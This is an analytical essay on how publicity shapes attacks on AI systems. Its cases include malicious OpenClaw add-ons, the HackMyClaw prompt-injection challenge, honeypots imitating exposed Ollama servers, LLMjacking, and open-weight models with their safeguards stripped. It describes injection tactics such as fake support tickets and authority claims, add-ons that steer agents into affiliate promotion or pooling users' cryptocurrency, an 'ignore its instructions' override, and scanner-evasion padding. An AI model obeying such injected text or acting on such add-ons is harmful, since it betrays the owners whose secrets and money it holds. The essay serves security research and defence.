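Published counts of malicious add-ons on ClawHub range from 14 to more than 800. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* gave the lowest figure, citing OpenSourceMalware's first findings.

| Source | Malicious add-ons | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | At least 14 | 27–29 January |
| OpenSourceMalware | 28 | 27–29 January, after updates |
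| ThaiCERT | More than 230 | 27 January–1 February |
| Koi | 341 of 2,857 | The whole registry in early February |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Everything found by 3 February |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 of 2,556 | Add-ons judged "likely malicious" |
| Koi | 824 of more than 10,700 | The registry on 16 February |

Most of the differences between the counts come from their dates, because criminals were adding more malicious add-ons every day. The counts also overlap, so adding them together would count some add-ons twice. Trend Micro, for example, noted that the malicious add-ons it found on ClawHub were largely the same as Koi's. By 23 February it had also identified more than 2,200 on GitHub, according to Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026), but that total may include copies of add-ons that ClawHub had already removed. Some of the remaining differences are careless errors. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills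 exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* gives more than 400 in its title but 386 in its text. Even 386 is slightly too high, because it includes a Tesla add-on that OpenSourceMalware itself lists as not malicious.

The figure of 49 is harder to explain. *ClawdPwned* assessed the add-ons against a standard list of security risks for language models, which may have led to different judgements. It also examined about 300 fewer add-ons than Koi did, so its copy of the registry may predate most of the mass uploads.

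Nearly all the malicious add-ons seem to have come from very few people. OpenSourceMalware's 386 came from only seven accounts, two of which appear to be connected, and it attributes 354 of them to a single account, hightower6eu. That account published the same add-on repeatedly under slightly different names, including 28 versions of a supposed automatic updater. Koi attributes 335 of its 341 to what appears to be one campaign. Although the number of malicious add-ons rose almost fourteenfold in about a week, fame may have attracted one energetic criminal group rather than hundreds of criminals.

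The number of victims is unknown. People downloaded hightower6eu's add-ons almost 7,000 times, but researchers may have made some of those downloads, and users who didn't follow the add-ons' instructions to install another program would have been safe.

Koi's count of malicious add-ons rose from 341 to 824 by 16 February, but the registry grew faster, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8%. A user who picked an add-on at random was therefore at less risk in mid-February than at the start of the month.

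### Password stealers and fake installers

On 26 January, Hudson Rock's *ClawdBot* (2026) claimed that the makers of three well-known password stealers, RedLine, Lumma and Vidar, were adapting them to target OpenClaw. The agent kept passwords, access keys and notes about its owner in ordinary text files, so a thief who got onto the computer could read them easily. But Hudson Rock, which sells protection against such theft, mostly described what the programs could already do, such as letting Vidar's operators change the list of files to steal at any time.

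In mid-February Hudson Rock reported that malware had stolen an OpenClaw agent's access token, its private key and a file describing how it should behave. The malware had no special component for OpenClaw. It collected files of certain types and from certain folders, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was probably a version of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018. Someone may have added OpenClaw's folder to the list of places to search, but that would be a much smaller adaptation than Hudson Rock implied in its January warning.

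Criminals also set up copies of OpenClaw's website. Intel 471 traces several to addresses registered on 2 and 3 February. One looked almost the same as the real site, but its "Download OpenClaw" button led to instructions for installing a password stealer.

Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* describes fake installers that were on GitHub from 2 to 10 February. One of them became the top suggestion when people asked Microsoft's Bing AI search for "OpenClaw Windows". The criminals had opened the two GitHub accounts in September 2025, two months before OpenClaw existed, and did nothing publicly with them until the end of January. They also reused a program they had originally called TradeAI. Huntress found a similar fake installer, dating from December, for ComfyUI, a program for making images with AI. Such criminals seem to keep accounts and malware ready and attach them to whatever becomes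 popular.

### How much of this was due to fame

The timing fits the idea that fame drew the attackers. OpenClaw had been public for two months when it went viral, and the first known malicious add-on appeared within days. But security researchers began looking only when OpenClaw became famous. OpenSourceMalware's team needed just a few minutes to find its first malicious add-on, so earlier ones could have gone unnoticed. An unguarded registry would probably have attracted some malware even without the fame, since Koi has seen this happen on other sites where programmers share code.

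The attackers also had little interest in Steinberger or his project once they had taken his account names. They wanted his users' money, so the number of users mattered, as in Carlini and colleagues' formula. OpenClaw's fame raised that number enormously.

Attackers could still use the name itself as bait. Koi found 29 malicious add-ons with names like "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", meant for people who mistyped the registry's name. A fake installer also depends on people searching for the real one. Many users were new to the program and in a hurry to try it, which made them easier to fool. In this case fame raised the number of attacks and probably also the chance that each would succeed.

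The people at risk were mostly unknown themselves. A member of the birdwatching club who installed OpenClaw in early February could have lost his savings to an attacker who had never heard of him or the club. Vasek and Moore found that obscure website owners were similarly exposed because they ran popular software.

The attacks continued after the initial excitement. ClawHub began screening add-ons with VirusTotal, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious ones that had got through between February and May. Two installed password stealers. A third had a file padded with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files.

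The other two made money from the agents themselves. One got the agent to recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The second had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new coin, and the publisher could buy a share of it cheaply before anyone else. The methods had become more specific to AI agents, but the motive was the same.

### The HackMyClaw challenge

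OpenClaw's users also faced prompt injection. Binns describes how a researcher, Matvey Kukuy, emailed malicious instructions to an OpenClaw agent, which followed them immediately. Irarrázaval, who used OpenClaw himself, wanted to know how easily this could happen to an agent running on one of the best models.

Irarrázaval set up an OpenClaw assistant named Fiu and gave it an email address and a file called secrets.env. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, calls Anthropic's most capable model at the time. His security instructions, about 15 lines long, told the assistant never to reveal the file, and never to run commands, change its own files or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. The challenge's website, HackMyClaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), invited anyone to try to extract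 the secret and promised a prize to the first person who succeeded.

On 17 February, the user hentrep posted the challenge to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, as *HackMyClaw* (2026). The prize that day was only $100, according to *Someone's Trying to Jailbreak My Cousins (And I'm Here For It)*, a blog post in the voice of another OpenClaw agent.

| | After three days | By late June |
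|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4,000 | About 6,000 |
| People | 1,600 senders | About 2,000 |
| Secrets leaked | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of using the model | $200 | $500 |

The later figures come from Willison (2026), *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. The numbers of people are approximate, because one person can write from several addresses.

In one email, an attacker claimed to be the assistant's future self, and in others, attackers demanded the file for a compliance audit or an emergency. Someone posed as an OpenClaw administrator, and several people wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. Irarrázaval thought fake support tickets and appeals to authority came closest to working, but he doesn't explain how he judged this.

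Two thirds of all the attempts came in the first three days, or more than 1,300 a day on average. The other 2,000 came over the next four months at most, or about 16 a day if the challenge stayed open throughout. Yet new sponsorship had raised the prize to $1,000 on 26 February. Attention seems to have brought in far more people than money did, though the lack of any success may also have put off latecomers. The money was never much of a reason to take part, since the original $100 divided among the first 1,600 senders comes to about six cents each.

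Although the software was the same, the challenge drew people who enjoyed the puzzle, not the thieves who had used the registry to attack OpenClaw's users a few weeks earlier.

The attention caused Irarrázaval problems even though the secret never leaked. Google suspended the assistant's account because the mass of incoming email and the rapid automated requests looked like fraud, and he needed three days to get it back. In the first three days, he paid about five cents for the model to read each email, which would be trivial for a large company but is a real expense for someone doing a weekend project. The rules forbade flooding the mailbox, and most people sent only a few emails, but together they had almost the effect of a denial-of-service attack.

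### Why the result is hard to apply elsewhere

The challenge can't show how much hostile attention an obscure assistant attracts when it becomes famous. Irarrázaval published the email address, invited attacks and offered a prize at the same time, so nobody can tell how many people would have attacked the assistant because of the publicity alone. There is also no record of attacks on the address before the post. There were presumably almost none, because hardly anyone knew the address, but the same would be true of any new mailbox.

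Most people also got only one real try at each idea. Replying to everyone would have been too expensive, so the website told participants that the assistant would not answer failed attempts. Without a reply, an attacker can't tell which part of an email nearly worked. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, but Irarrázaval considered a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant more dangerous.

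The rules allowed attacks only by email, which excluded the malicious add-ons and fake installers that had done the actual damage to OpenClaw's users. Even if an assistant resists every email attack, its owner can still install a malicious add-on.

The strength of the model matters as well. Irarrázaval suspected that weaker models would have failed and wanted to test some. Willison, a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, took the result as a sign that AI companies' efforts to train models against such attacks were working. He still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attacks don't rule out a cleverer one succeeding.

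### What the flood of attacks did to the assistant

The assistant's behavior changed during the challenge. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". This was correct, and some emails had made it easier to guess by congratulating the assistant on reaching the top of Hacker News. It replied to one of them that the congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets.

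After a few hundred attacks, the assistant also began skipping emails that it labelled as prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. It was unlikely to obey emails it skipped, so some of the 4,000 failures may be poor evidence of how persuasive the emails were.

A language model interprets each message in light of the other text in its context. The assistant checked its mailbox every hour at first, and later every three hours. At the average rate of the first three days, it would have found about 56 new emails at each hourly check or 167 at each three-hourly check. If it read them together, a well-forged support ticket requesting secrets.env would have looked suspicious because dozens of cruder emails were requesting the same file. OpenClaw agents also keep notes between sessions, so a suspicion the assistant wrote down could affect how it treated later emails.

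A quiet inbox would have none of these warnings. The birdwatching club's assistant might receive 40 emails about herons and one, apparently from the treasurer, asking for the password to the club's bank account. Nothing in the heron emails would suggest that the request was an attack. The same model with the same instructions might refuse it as firmly as Fiu did, but the challenge didn't test that.

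The flood of emails may have made little difference. The first 500 or so had already failed when the assistant noted that it was probably in an exercise, and Opus 4.6 may be good enough to have resisted the rest in any setting. Mass attack could even make an agent less safe. Irarrázaval saw the assistant's behaviour drift as the emails piled up, and an agent that thinks it is in an exercise might decide that no real secret is at stake.

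A better test would send the same attacks one at a time to fresh copies of the assistant, each with an inbox full of ordinary correspondence. If more attacks succeeded, the difference would show how much the flood had protected the assistant. The test should also measure how often the assistant refused or ignored legitimate requests. An assistant that treats congratulations as a possible trick keeps its secrets but is less useful, and the owner of a real inbox would soon want it to be more trusting.

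Any protective effect would mainly help agents that read many strangers' messages together or remember earlier ones. A public chatbot usually handles each person's conversation separately, so the model can't detect that thousands of other people are trying the same trick. The company's staff would have to notice the pattern and improve its defences.

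## Attacks on AI servers nobody has advertised

OpenClaw and the HackMyClaw assistant drew attackers after thousands of people had heard of them, but most people who run AI on their own servers never get that attention. To find out what reaches such servers anyway, researchers have put decoy servers, called honeypots, on the internet without announcing them. Visits to the honeypots show the minimum level of untargeted attacks, or floor (F).

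### How a private server becomes public

Many of these decoys imitate Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Other programs can send it requests without a password. This is fairly safe in a normal installation, which accepts requests only from the same computer. But many people install Ollama through Docker, a tool for running programs in self-contained packages, and the standard Docker instructions make Ollama accessible from other machines. Online tutorials also tell readers to allow this access so that they can use the model from a second computer. If no firewall blocks outsiders, anyone on the internet can send prompts to the owner's models, delete them or install new ones.

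Finding such a server takes little skill. Ollama normally uses the same numbered channel, or port, on every machine, so a scanner can try that port at each of about four billion internet addresses and note which reply. Xu, Li and colleagues did this daily for a year from February 2025 and found about 13,000 open servers on an average day (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026). At ten requests a second, a criminal with that list could try every server in about 22 minutes.

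Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 addresses over the year, but there may have been fewer owners, because home connections and rented servers can change address. A quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and about 6,600 were open on at least 180 days. Owners rarely repaired their servers. For each of five known flaws, fewer than 3% of the addresses running an affected version were running a repaired one by the end, although many of the others had disappeared. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security firm SentinelLABS, also found a small lasting core, about 23,000 of the 175,108 servers it saw over 293 days. Nearly half of the servers in that study offered models that could use tools, for example to run code, so a stranger might get more than text out of them.

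Attackers don't need to run their own scans, because Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices, publish what they find. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of being listed, using decoys for older services such as web pages and remote login. They hid eight decoys from both search engines and let one engine or the other find a service on each of 18 more. Web servers that Censys listed received four times as much malicious traffic per hour as the hidden ones.

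Seven other decoys had addresses where the search engines had once listed a different web page. They received 7.3 times as much malicious web traffic as the control group, even though the researchers hid them from the search engines too. A hobbyist who rents a server can therefore get more malicious traffic because its address was listed under an earlier tenant. A listing made a smaller difference for remote login.

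### Four decoys over 84 days

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) give the most detailed account of what reaches an open Ollama server. From 29 June to 20 September 2026, they ran two decoys in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of what a visitor had done and could do simple sums or repeat a phrase. None ran a model. To make the decoys convincing, the researchers added delays, including almost a minute when a visitor asked for a model that a real server would first have to load.

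The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 866 requests per decoy per day. Most visitors only checked what was running.

| What the visitor did | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked which models or which version of Ollama the server had | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Tried to use a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Tried to install, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

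Even the attempts to use a model were mostly tests. More than half were arithmetic problems, such as 7 multiplied by 8, and thousands more asked the model to repeat a number or spell a meaningless word backwards. These are easy ways for a program to check that a working model is answering.

Traffic to the unadvertised decoys varied nearly eightfold, from about 244 requests a day to 1,859. One address sent 63,690 requests to the busiest decoy, while a typical address sent two or three. Decoys with fixed answers received more than twice as many requests as the more sophisticated ones, from a similar number of addresses, perhaps because some programs kept retrying when the answers made no sense.

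Chance and a few persistent programs can cause one server to receive eight times as many requests as another, so a difference of that size between a well-known company's server and a hobbyist's would not by itself show that fame attracts attacks. Izhikevich and colleagues saw an even larger difference with older services, where one of four identical decoys in Singapore received visits from about a thousand times as many addresses on a particular network as the other three did.

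Elzer and colleagues describe only one other academic measurement, HIVE-AI, a decoy by Yáñez and Tobón that imitated five AI services at a single site. It received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, or 834 a day. That is very close to the Danish average, but probably by chance, since the Danish decoys differed so much from one another.

### What the attackers wanted

Elzer and colleagues give no total for the real attacks, but the requests they describe had several aims, including free computing. Visitors asked the decoys to install models 3,832 times. More than half of those requests appear to have been tests of whether the server would accept commands, but about 1,500 named usable models. Other visitors sent prompts for models that Ollama reaches through a cloud provider, where the server's owner may have to pay for the answers.

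Another 172 requests told the model to pretend to be a specific, more capable one. The researchers don't explain this, but someone reselling stolen access might want customers to think they are getting a better model.

Some attackers wanted to use the computer rather than the model. Cryptocurrency mining earns coins through enormous numbers of calculations, so it is an easy way to make money if somebody else pays for the electricity. A few visitors tried to get a mining program onto the server by hiding it in the settings of a new model. This can't have been common, because the decoys received only 121 requests to create a model, from 16 addresses.

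Other visitors wanted credentials. In 55 requests, they tried to reach files such as the server's password list or the keys to its owner's cloud accounts. Some asked the model for passwords and secrets.

In 27 requests, someone tried to make a model tell its users that hackers had found a way in and would welcome a bitcoin donation. The message said "we're a small business & we employ many engineers". In five other requests, someone tried to install a character named Drakonchik, "an AI with a soul", that would recruit students to a research institute for countries left behind by American and Chinese AI. The message was political, but the sender had no quarrel with the server's owner and only wanted another place to spread it.

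Only 19 requests, about one per decoy every two and a half weeks, tested whether a model would refuse something harmful, such as explaining how to make methamphetamine. By contrast, Irarrázaval's assistant received thousands of attacks in the first three days after it became famous. Grosse and Ebert found that trying to get round a refusal is common among regular chatbot users. Almost the only sign that anyone was having fun with the Danish decoys came from a visitor who told the model in French to ignore its instructions and provide the link for a rickroll, an old internet prank.

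People have little reason to jailbreak an open server's model, which partly explains the difference. Anyone who wanted forbidden answers could try to replace the model instead of persuading it, and visitors made 501 requests to install abliterated models, which no longer refuse. They also had no audience and no company to embarrass. However, the decoys couldn't hold a real conversation, so a person who wanted to jailbreak one would have left after a message or two if they noticed this.

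The lack of a real model may have hidden other kinds of misuse too. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack third parties, but the decoys could only do sums and repeat phrases, so they were no use for running hacking agents. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers took over exposed AI servers and used them to run autonomous hacking agents against other people's systems.

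### A market in stolen access

Security firms call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking". *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how stolen access can reach buyers. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Their decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. They linked some of this activity to silver.inc, a website that offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

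In their account, scanning programs first find exposed AI servers. A computer connected with silver.inc then tests which ones work, which models they offer and how good the answers are, typically two to eight hours after the public scans. Finally, silver.inc sells the access. Buyers want a cheap model and don't need to know whose server runs it or whose account pays for it. The decoys are good evidence of what the tester was looking for, but they can't show how much of the access silver.inc sells came from exposed servers.

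The model's fame does play a part in this trade, even when the deployer is unknown. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw visitors ask its Ollama decoys for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, among others. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for misconfigured servers that pass requests on to these commercial models. An unknown deployer can be worth robbing because it pays for access to a well-known developer's product. The models are also very capable, so it is impossible to tell how much their names add to the price.

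A key to a commercial model is valuable even if the key's owner runs no model. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) planted fake keys to Amazon's cloud on decoy computers. On 29 August, a visitor took 17 sets of keys and within ten seconds was trying them on Amazon's cheapest text model. The thief may have been checking the keys before selling them, looking for free use of the model, or finding out what else they gave access to.

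*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes underground markets for these keys and victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the same research found charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the upper end of losses at $1 million. These figures come from investigations at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Companies are more likely to call in investigators after an expensive theft, and a hobbyist whose account has a spending limit could not lose nearly as much.

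Other AI programs attract similar thieves. In Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, attackers mined cryptocurrency on decoys, searched them for keys and asked them which company's model they used. Some sent out instructions to run a command, without knowing whose agents would read them, and waited to see which agents ran it, so prompt injection can also be untargeted.

At least one victim was a real system. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes a server that passed requests to Amazon's paid AI models. Intruders used the server, which had privileged access to those models, to mine cryptocurrency.

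### How many attackers there were

A few computers often account for most of the traffic in security firms' counts of attacks on AI decoys, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean there are many attackers. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports another such count, for decoys of Ollama and three other AI programs.

| Decoys | Period | Recorded activity | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025–January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses sent 80,469 |
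| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025–January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | At least two separate campaigns |
| Zenity Labs | February–June 2026 | About 60,000 greetings and version checks | 235 addresses |
| Elzer and colleagues | June–September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 addresses |

The totals are not comparable, because a session can contain many requests and not all the firms say how many decoys they used. The two busy addresses in GreyNoise's data sent 88% of its sessions in eleven days, starting on 28 December. That was more than 7,000 a day, compared with roughly 100 a day during the rest of the period, so a daily average for the whole period would be misleading.

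*Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes the same concentration. Bruneau noticed in March that someone had begun searching his decoy for files where AI programs keep their keys. In a database of reports from many other decoys, every such search seemed to come from a single address.

The number of addresses is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one person can rent computers in several countries. The thefts of the fake Amazon keys came from six addresses on three continents in six days, and hrbrmstr could not tell whether one person or several were behind them. Counts from different firms can also include the same attacker. In a longer version of their report, Cohen and Fogel identify the address that tested servers for silver.inc, and it is one of the two that dominated GreyNoise's data. The two reports therefore partly describe the same activity and are not independent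 evidence of a trend.

### How many of them were hostile

Much of the scanning may be harmless. Shodan and Censys scan constantly, and academics do too. Xu and colleagues surveyed open Ollama servers daily, which would have looked like reconnaissance to anyone running a decoy. According to Izhikevich and colleagues, GreyNoise, a company that identifies scanners, could not classify 78% of the scanning addresses it observed in 2022.

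GreyNoise judged that one of the two campaigns it observed was probably the work of security researchers or bug bounty hunters, even though it used 62 addresses in 27 countries and surged over Christmas. It attributed the other to a professional criminal, partly because the two addresses used had a long history of trying to exploit known flaws. That history is much better evidence of bad intent than the messages sent from those addresses, which were mostly "hi" and a question about how many states there are in the United States.

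Zenity Labs has a weaker argument. The requests it counted contained no exploits, and it admits that researchers use the same methods. It infers a malicious campaign because there were many requests and security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses, but a large research scan would also send many requests and might well be flagged. One visitor was more suspicious because it tried 40 different keys, including a well-known default.

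All these firms also profit when people are alarmed. Cohen and Fogel, for example, write that the volume of attacks on their decoys "confirms systematic targeting", but a program that tries every address on the internet would also produce a high volume. The Danish researchers, who had no product to sell, also found attempts at theft and mining, but most of the activity they recorded was programs requesting a list of the models on a server.

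### What obscurity does and does not prevent

Almost all attackers who want an audience seem to ignore AI servers whose owners are unknown. Over 84 days, the Danish decoys received no reported threats against their owner, no political demands and hardly any attempts to make a model say something embarrassing. But a decoy would not record attacks by people who know the owner, such as a hobbyist's friends, customers or enemies. A bored member or a disgruntled former treasurer could still attack the birdwatching club's bot.

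Obscurity doesn't stop a program that tries every address. It may not even delay one for long, since a new server can appear on Shodan or Censys without its owner publicising it. If AI servers resemble the web servers that Izhikevich and colleagues tested, staying off those lists would reduce attacks, but the researchers' hidden decoys still received malicious traffic. Attackers are also automating the steps that follow a scan. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

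Scanners send requests even to servers nobody has advertised, but those requests pose little serious danger to a well-secured server. A server that accepts requests only from its own computer would not answer them, and one behind a strong password would give the scanners little to use. A famous company's exposed servers face the same programs, but the company is more likely than a hobbyist to have someone whose job is to find and close those servers. A hobbyist's forgotten setting may be enough to let a stranger in, and the first sign could be a slow computer or a surprising bill.

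## How fame affects the misuse of open-weight models

Some visitors to the Danish decoys tried to install altered models that no longer refuse requests. People who misuse such a model only need to know that it exists, and never have to contact its original developer.

Fame could affect the misuse of open-weight models in three ways. People may prefer to alter well-known models, criminals may spread malware under well-known names, and criminals may choose well-known models for their crimes. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because the models that people alter most are not necessarily the ones that criminals use.

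### What the developer can't see

A company that runs its own chatbot can record jailbreak attempts, close accounts and retrain the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these measures stop working once people have the weights. They run the model on their own computers, so the developer never receives their prompts, and they can switch off any separate filter that came with it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

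Misuse of downloaded copies is also independent of attacks on the developer's own service. The January 2025 attacks on DeepSeek did not affect copies of its models that people had already downloaded, and DeepSeek cannot know what people do with those copies.

The main public evidence of how much open-weight models are used is the number of downloads on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing them. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person can download a model many times and pass it on to others. Some developers require users to log in before downloading, but Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that third parties who repost a model don't have to require a login.

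### Counting the altered copies

To count models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". The search terms also included "roleplay", so the total may include models with intact safeguards. But when Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the models, they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unaltered models.

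In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started with models they knew to be uncensored and traced other models built from them or trained on the same data. They then used a program to classify 17,104 models based on these links. They tested 84 of the models it had labelled uncensored and found that all 84 were.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, combined a keyword search with a check by GPT-5, which sorted 17,727 candidates. No human verified the results. More recently, Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported a simple count of models with certain tags.

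| Source | Count | Data up to | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | March 2025 | Altered models and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Keyword matches, after removing other kinds of model |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | March 2026 | 3,471 altered models, 8,164 compressed copies of them, 547 merged models and 178 datasets |
| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 | July 2026 | Models tagged as altered |

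The models in Lin and colleagues' study averaged 15,461 downloads each, and 25 had more than a million. These figures are easy to misread because seven of the ten most popular models came straight from their original developers, the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, which had released them with few or no safeguards. Those seven account for about 40% of all the downloads.

Sokhansanj's total of 43 million downloads is probably a better guide to demand for altered models. It is only slightly more than the 38 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from five accounts made up 61% of the altered-model downloads.

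All the studies found rapid growth in altered models. In 10a Labs' data, people published about 89 newly altered models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, mainly because a new tool automated the work. The tool also brought in hundreds of people who had never published an altered model before. No sudden change in any developer's fame could explain such a jump.

Counts of repositories, the pages that hold the models, also exaggerate the number of distinct models. Volunteers make compressed copies of altered models so that they can run on ordinary computers, and 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original. One prolific maker's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. A popular model can therefore dominate the count even if only one person altered it.

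### Whether people prefer famous models

Four model families account for most of the altered models, according to 10a Labs. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each make up about 30%, Google's Gemma about 10% and Mistral about 9%. All four are well known to people who run models at home, but not necessarily to the general public.

The developer's public fame does not seem to be decisive. Despite their fame, OpenAI and Microsoft together with the remaining Western developers account for only about 9%, roughly the same as Mistral alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had been out for just seven months when the data ended, so they had less time to accumulate copies. Microsoft's Phi family had more time, but its share of Sokhansanj's repositories fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions.

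DeepSeek is another exception. It was one of the three most downloaded families of 2025, according to Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), and probably the most talked about. Yet the Chinese families other than Qwen, DeepSeek included, together make up less than 8% of 10a Labs' altered models. This is probably because DeepSeek's best-known models are far too big to run on a home computer. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of 10a Labs' collection, and Qwen, Llama and Gemma all come in such sizes. DeepSeek did release smaller models, but it built them on Qwen and Llama, so researchers may have counted altered versions under those names.

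The licence seems to matter much less. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes that Google's terms for Gemma 2 forbade attempts to bypass its safety filters. Gemma's share of Sokhansanj's repositories still rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. Many people who use altered models also ignore licences. Lin and colleagues found that about a quarter of the altered models behind commercial websites had licences that ruled out such use.

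Sokhansanj suggests that some safeguards are harder to remove, which might explain Phi's decline. That difficulty can't fully protect popular models in general, because researchers bypassed the safeguards of all 21 they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. But some may have taken much more work than others, and a volunteer with limited time would choose an easy one.

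The simplest explanation is that people alter the models they already use. Chinese models made up over 45% of the 2025 downloads that Praas and colleagues examined, and between 43% and 55% of the new repositories that 10a Labs examined in each quarter from the spring of 2025. 10a Labs concluded that people altered Qwen because it was widely used, not because they had a particular interest in Chinese models. Fame helps a model become widely used, but so do quality and a convenient size, and none of these studies separates their effects.

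Popularity may influence which altered copy people download more than quality does. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a hobbyist's comparison of 23 altered versions of one Gemma 4 model, found that the most damaged version was also the most popular, with 796,331 downloads compared with 55,337 for the next. Many users evidently didn't compare quality before choosing, although automated downloads could account for some of the gap.

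### How quickly altered copies appear

Altered copies of a prominent model can appear within a day. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on Friday 14 August 2026. According to Engenious, a software company, someone published an altered version on Saturday, and a version for home computers followed on Sunday. By Monday, people had downloaded Saturday's version 4,285 times. Larger models don't necessarily take much longer. *Guardrails under test*, an article about Tech Against Terrorism's tests of AI models, reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release.

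The best comparison with a less famous model comes from *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, which looked for altered copies of ten models in November 2026 and found them for all but OLMo-2-32B. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI had released that model in March 2025. It is about the same size as Qwen3.8-27B, and its licence is just as permissive, but after 20 months nobody else seemed to have published an altered version.

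The difference may simply be that OLMo-2 had too few users. If one user in 100,000 altered a model and published the result, a model with 10 million users would gain about 100 altered versions, while one with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of gaining any, even if nobody cared about the developer's name. Age doesn't explain the difference, because the same search found altered copies of Google and Mistral models from 2024. People don't avoid OLMo-2's developer altogether either, since its newer Olmo 3.1 was among the nine.

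One obscure model is very little evidence, and OLMo-2 did not stay unaltered. The researcher who found no altered versions of it then made five and published them. People have to log in and share their contact details to download these versions, but approval is automatic. Being little known can delay the first altered copy of a model, but only until one interested person makes one.

### Malware under famous names

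Criminals can also exploit a model's name without using the model. The Hacker News reports that in late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version that the security company HiddenLayer found on Hugging Face on 7 May. The criminals had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a file. On Windows, that file installed a program that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts.

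The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes that the criminals inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names in one of two simple patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The criminals used OpenAI's fame and apparently also faked the model's popularity to make the page look trustworthy. The number of real victims is unknown.

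HiddenLayer found six more malicious repositories that fetched their commands from the same web address, all uploaded from another account on 24 April. Five had names referring to Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM (from the Chinese developer Zhipu) or Gemma. The sixth used the much less familiar name Bonsai. This fits a preference for famous names, but uploading a fake takes almost no money or effort, so criminals have little reason to leave out obscure ones. One of the five advertised an "uncensored" version of Gemma, so the intended victims included people looking for models with their safeguards removed.

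As with the fake OpenClaw installers, the criminals were after users, so even perfect security at OpenAI would not have prevented the theft.

### Which models offenders use

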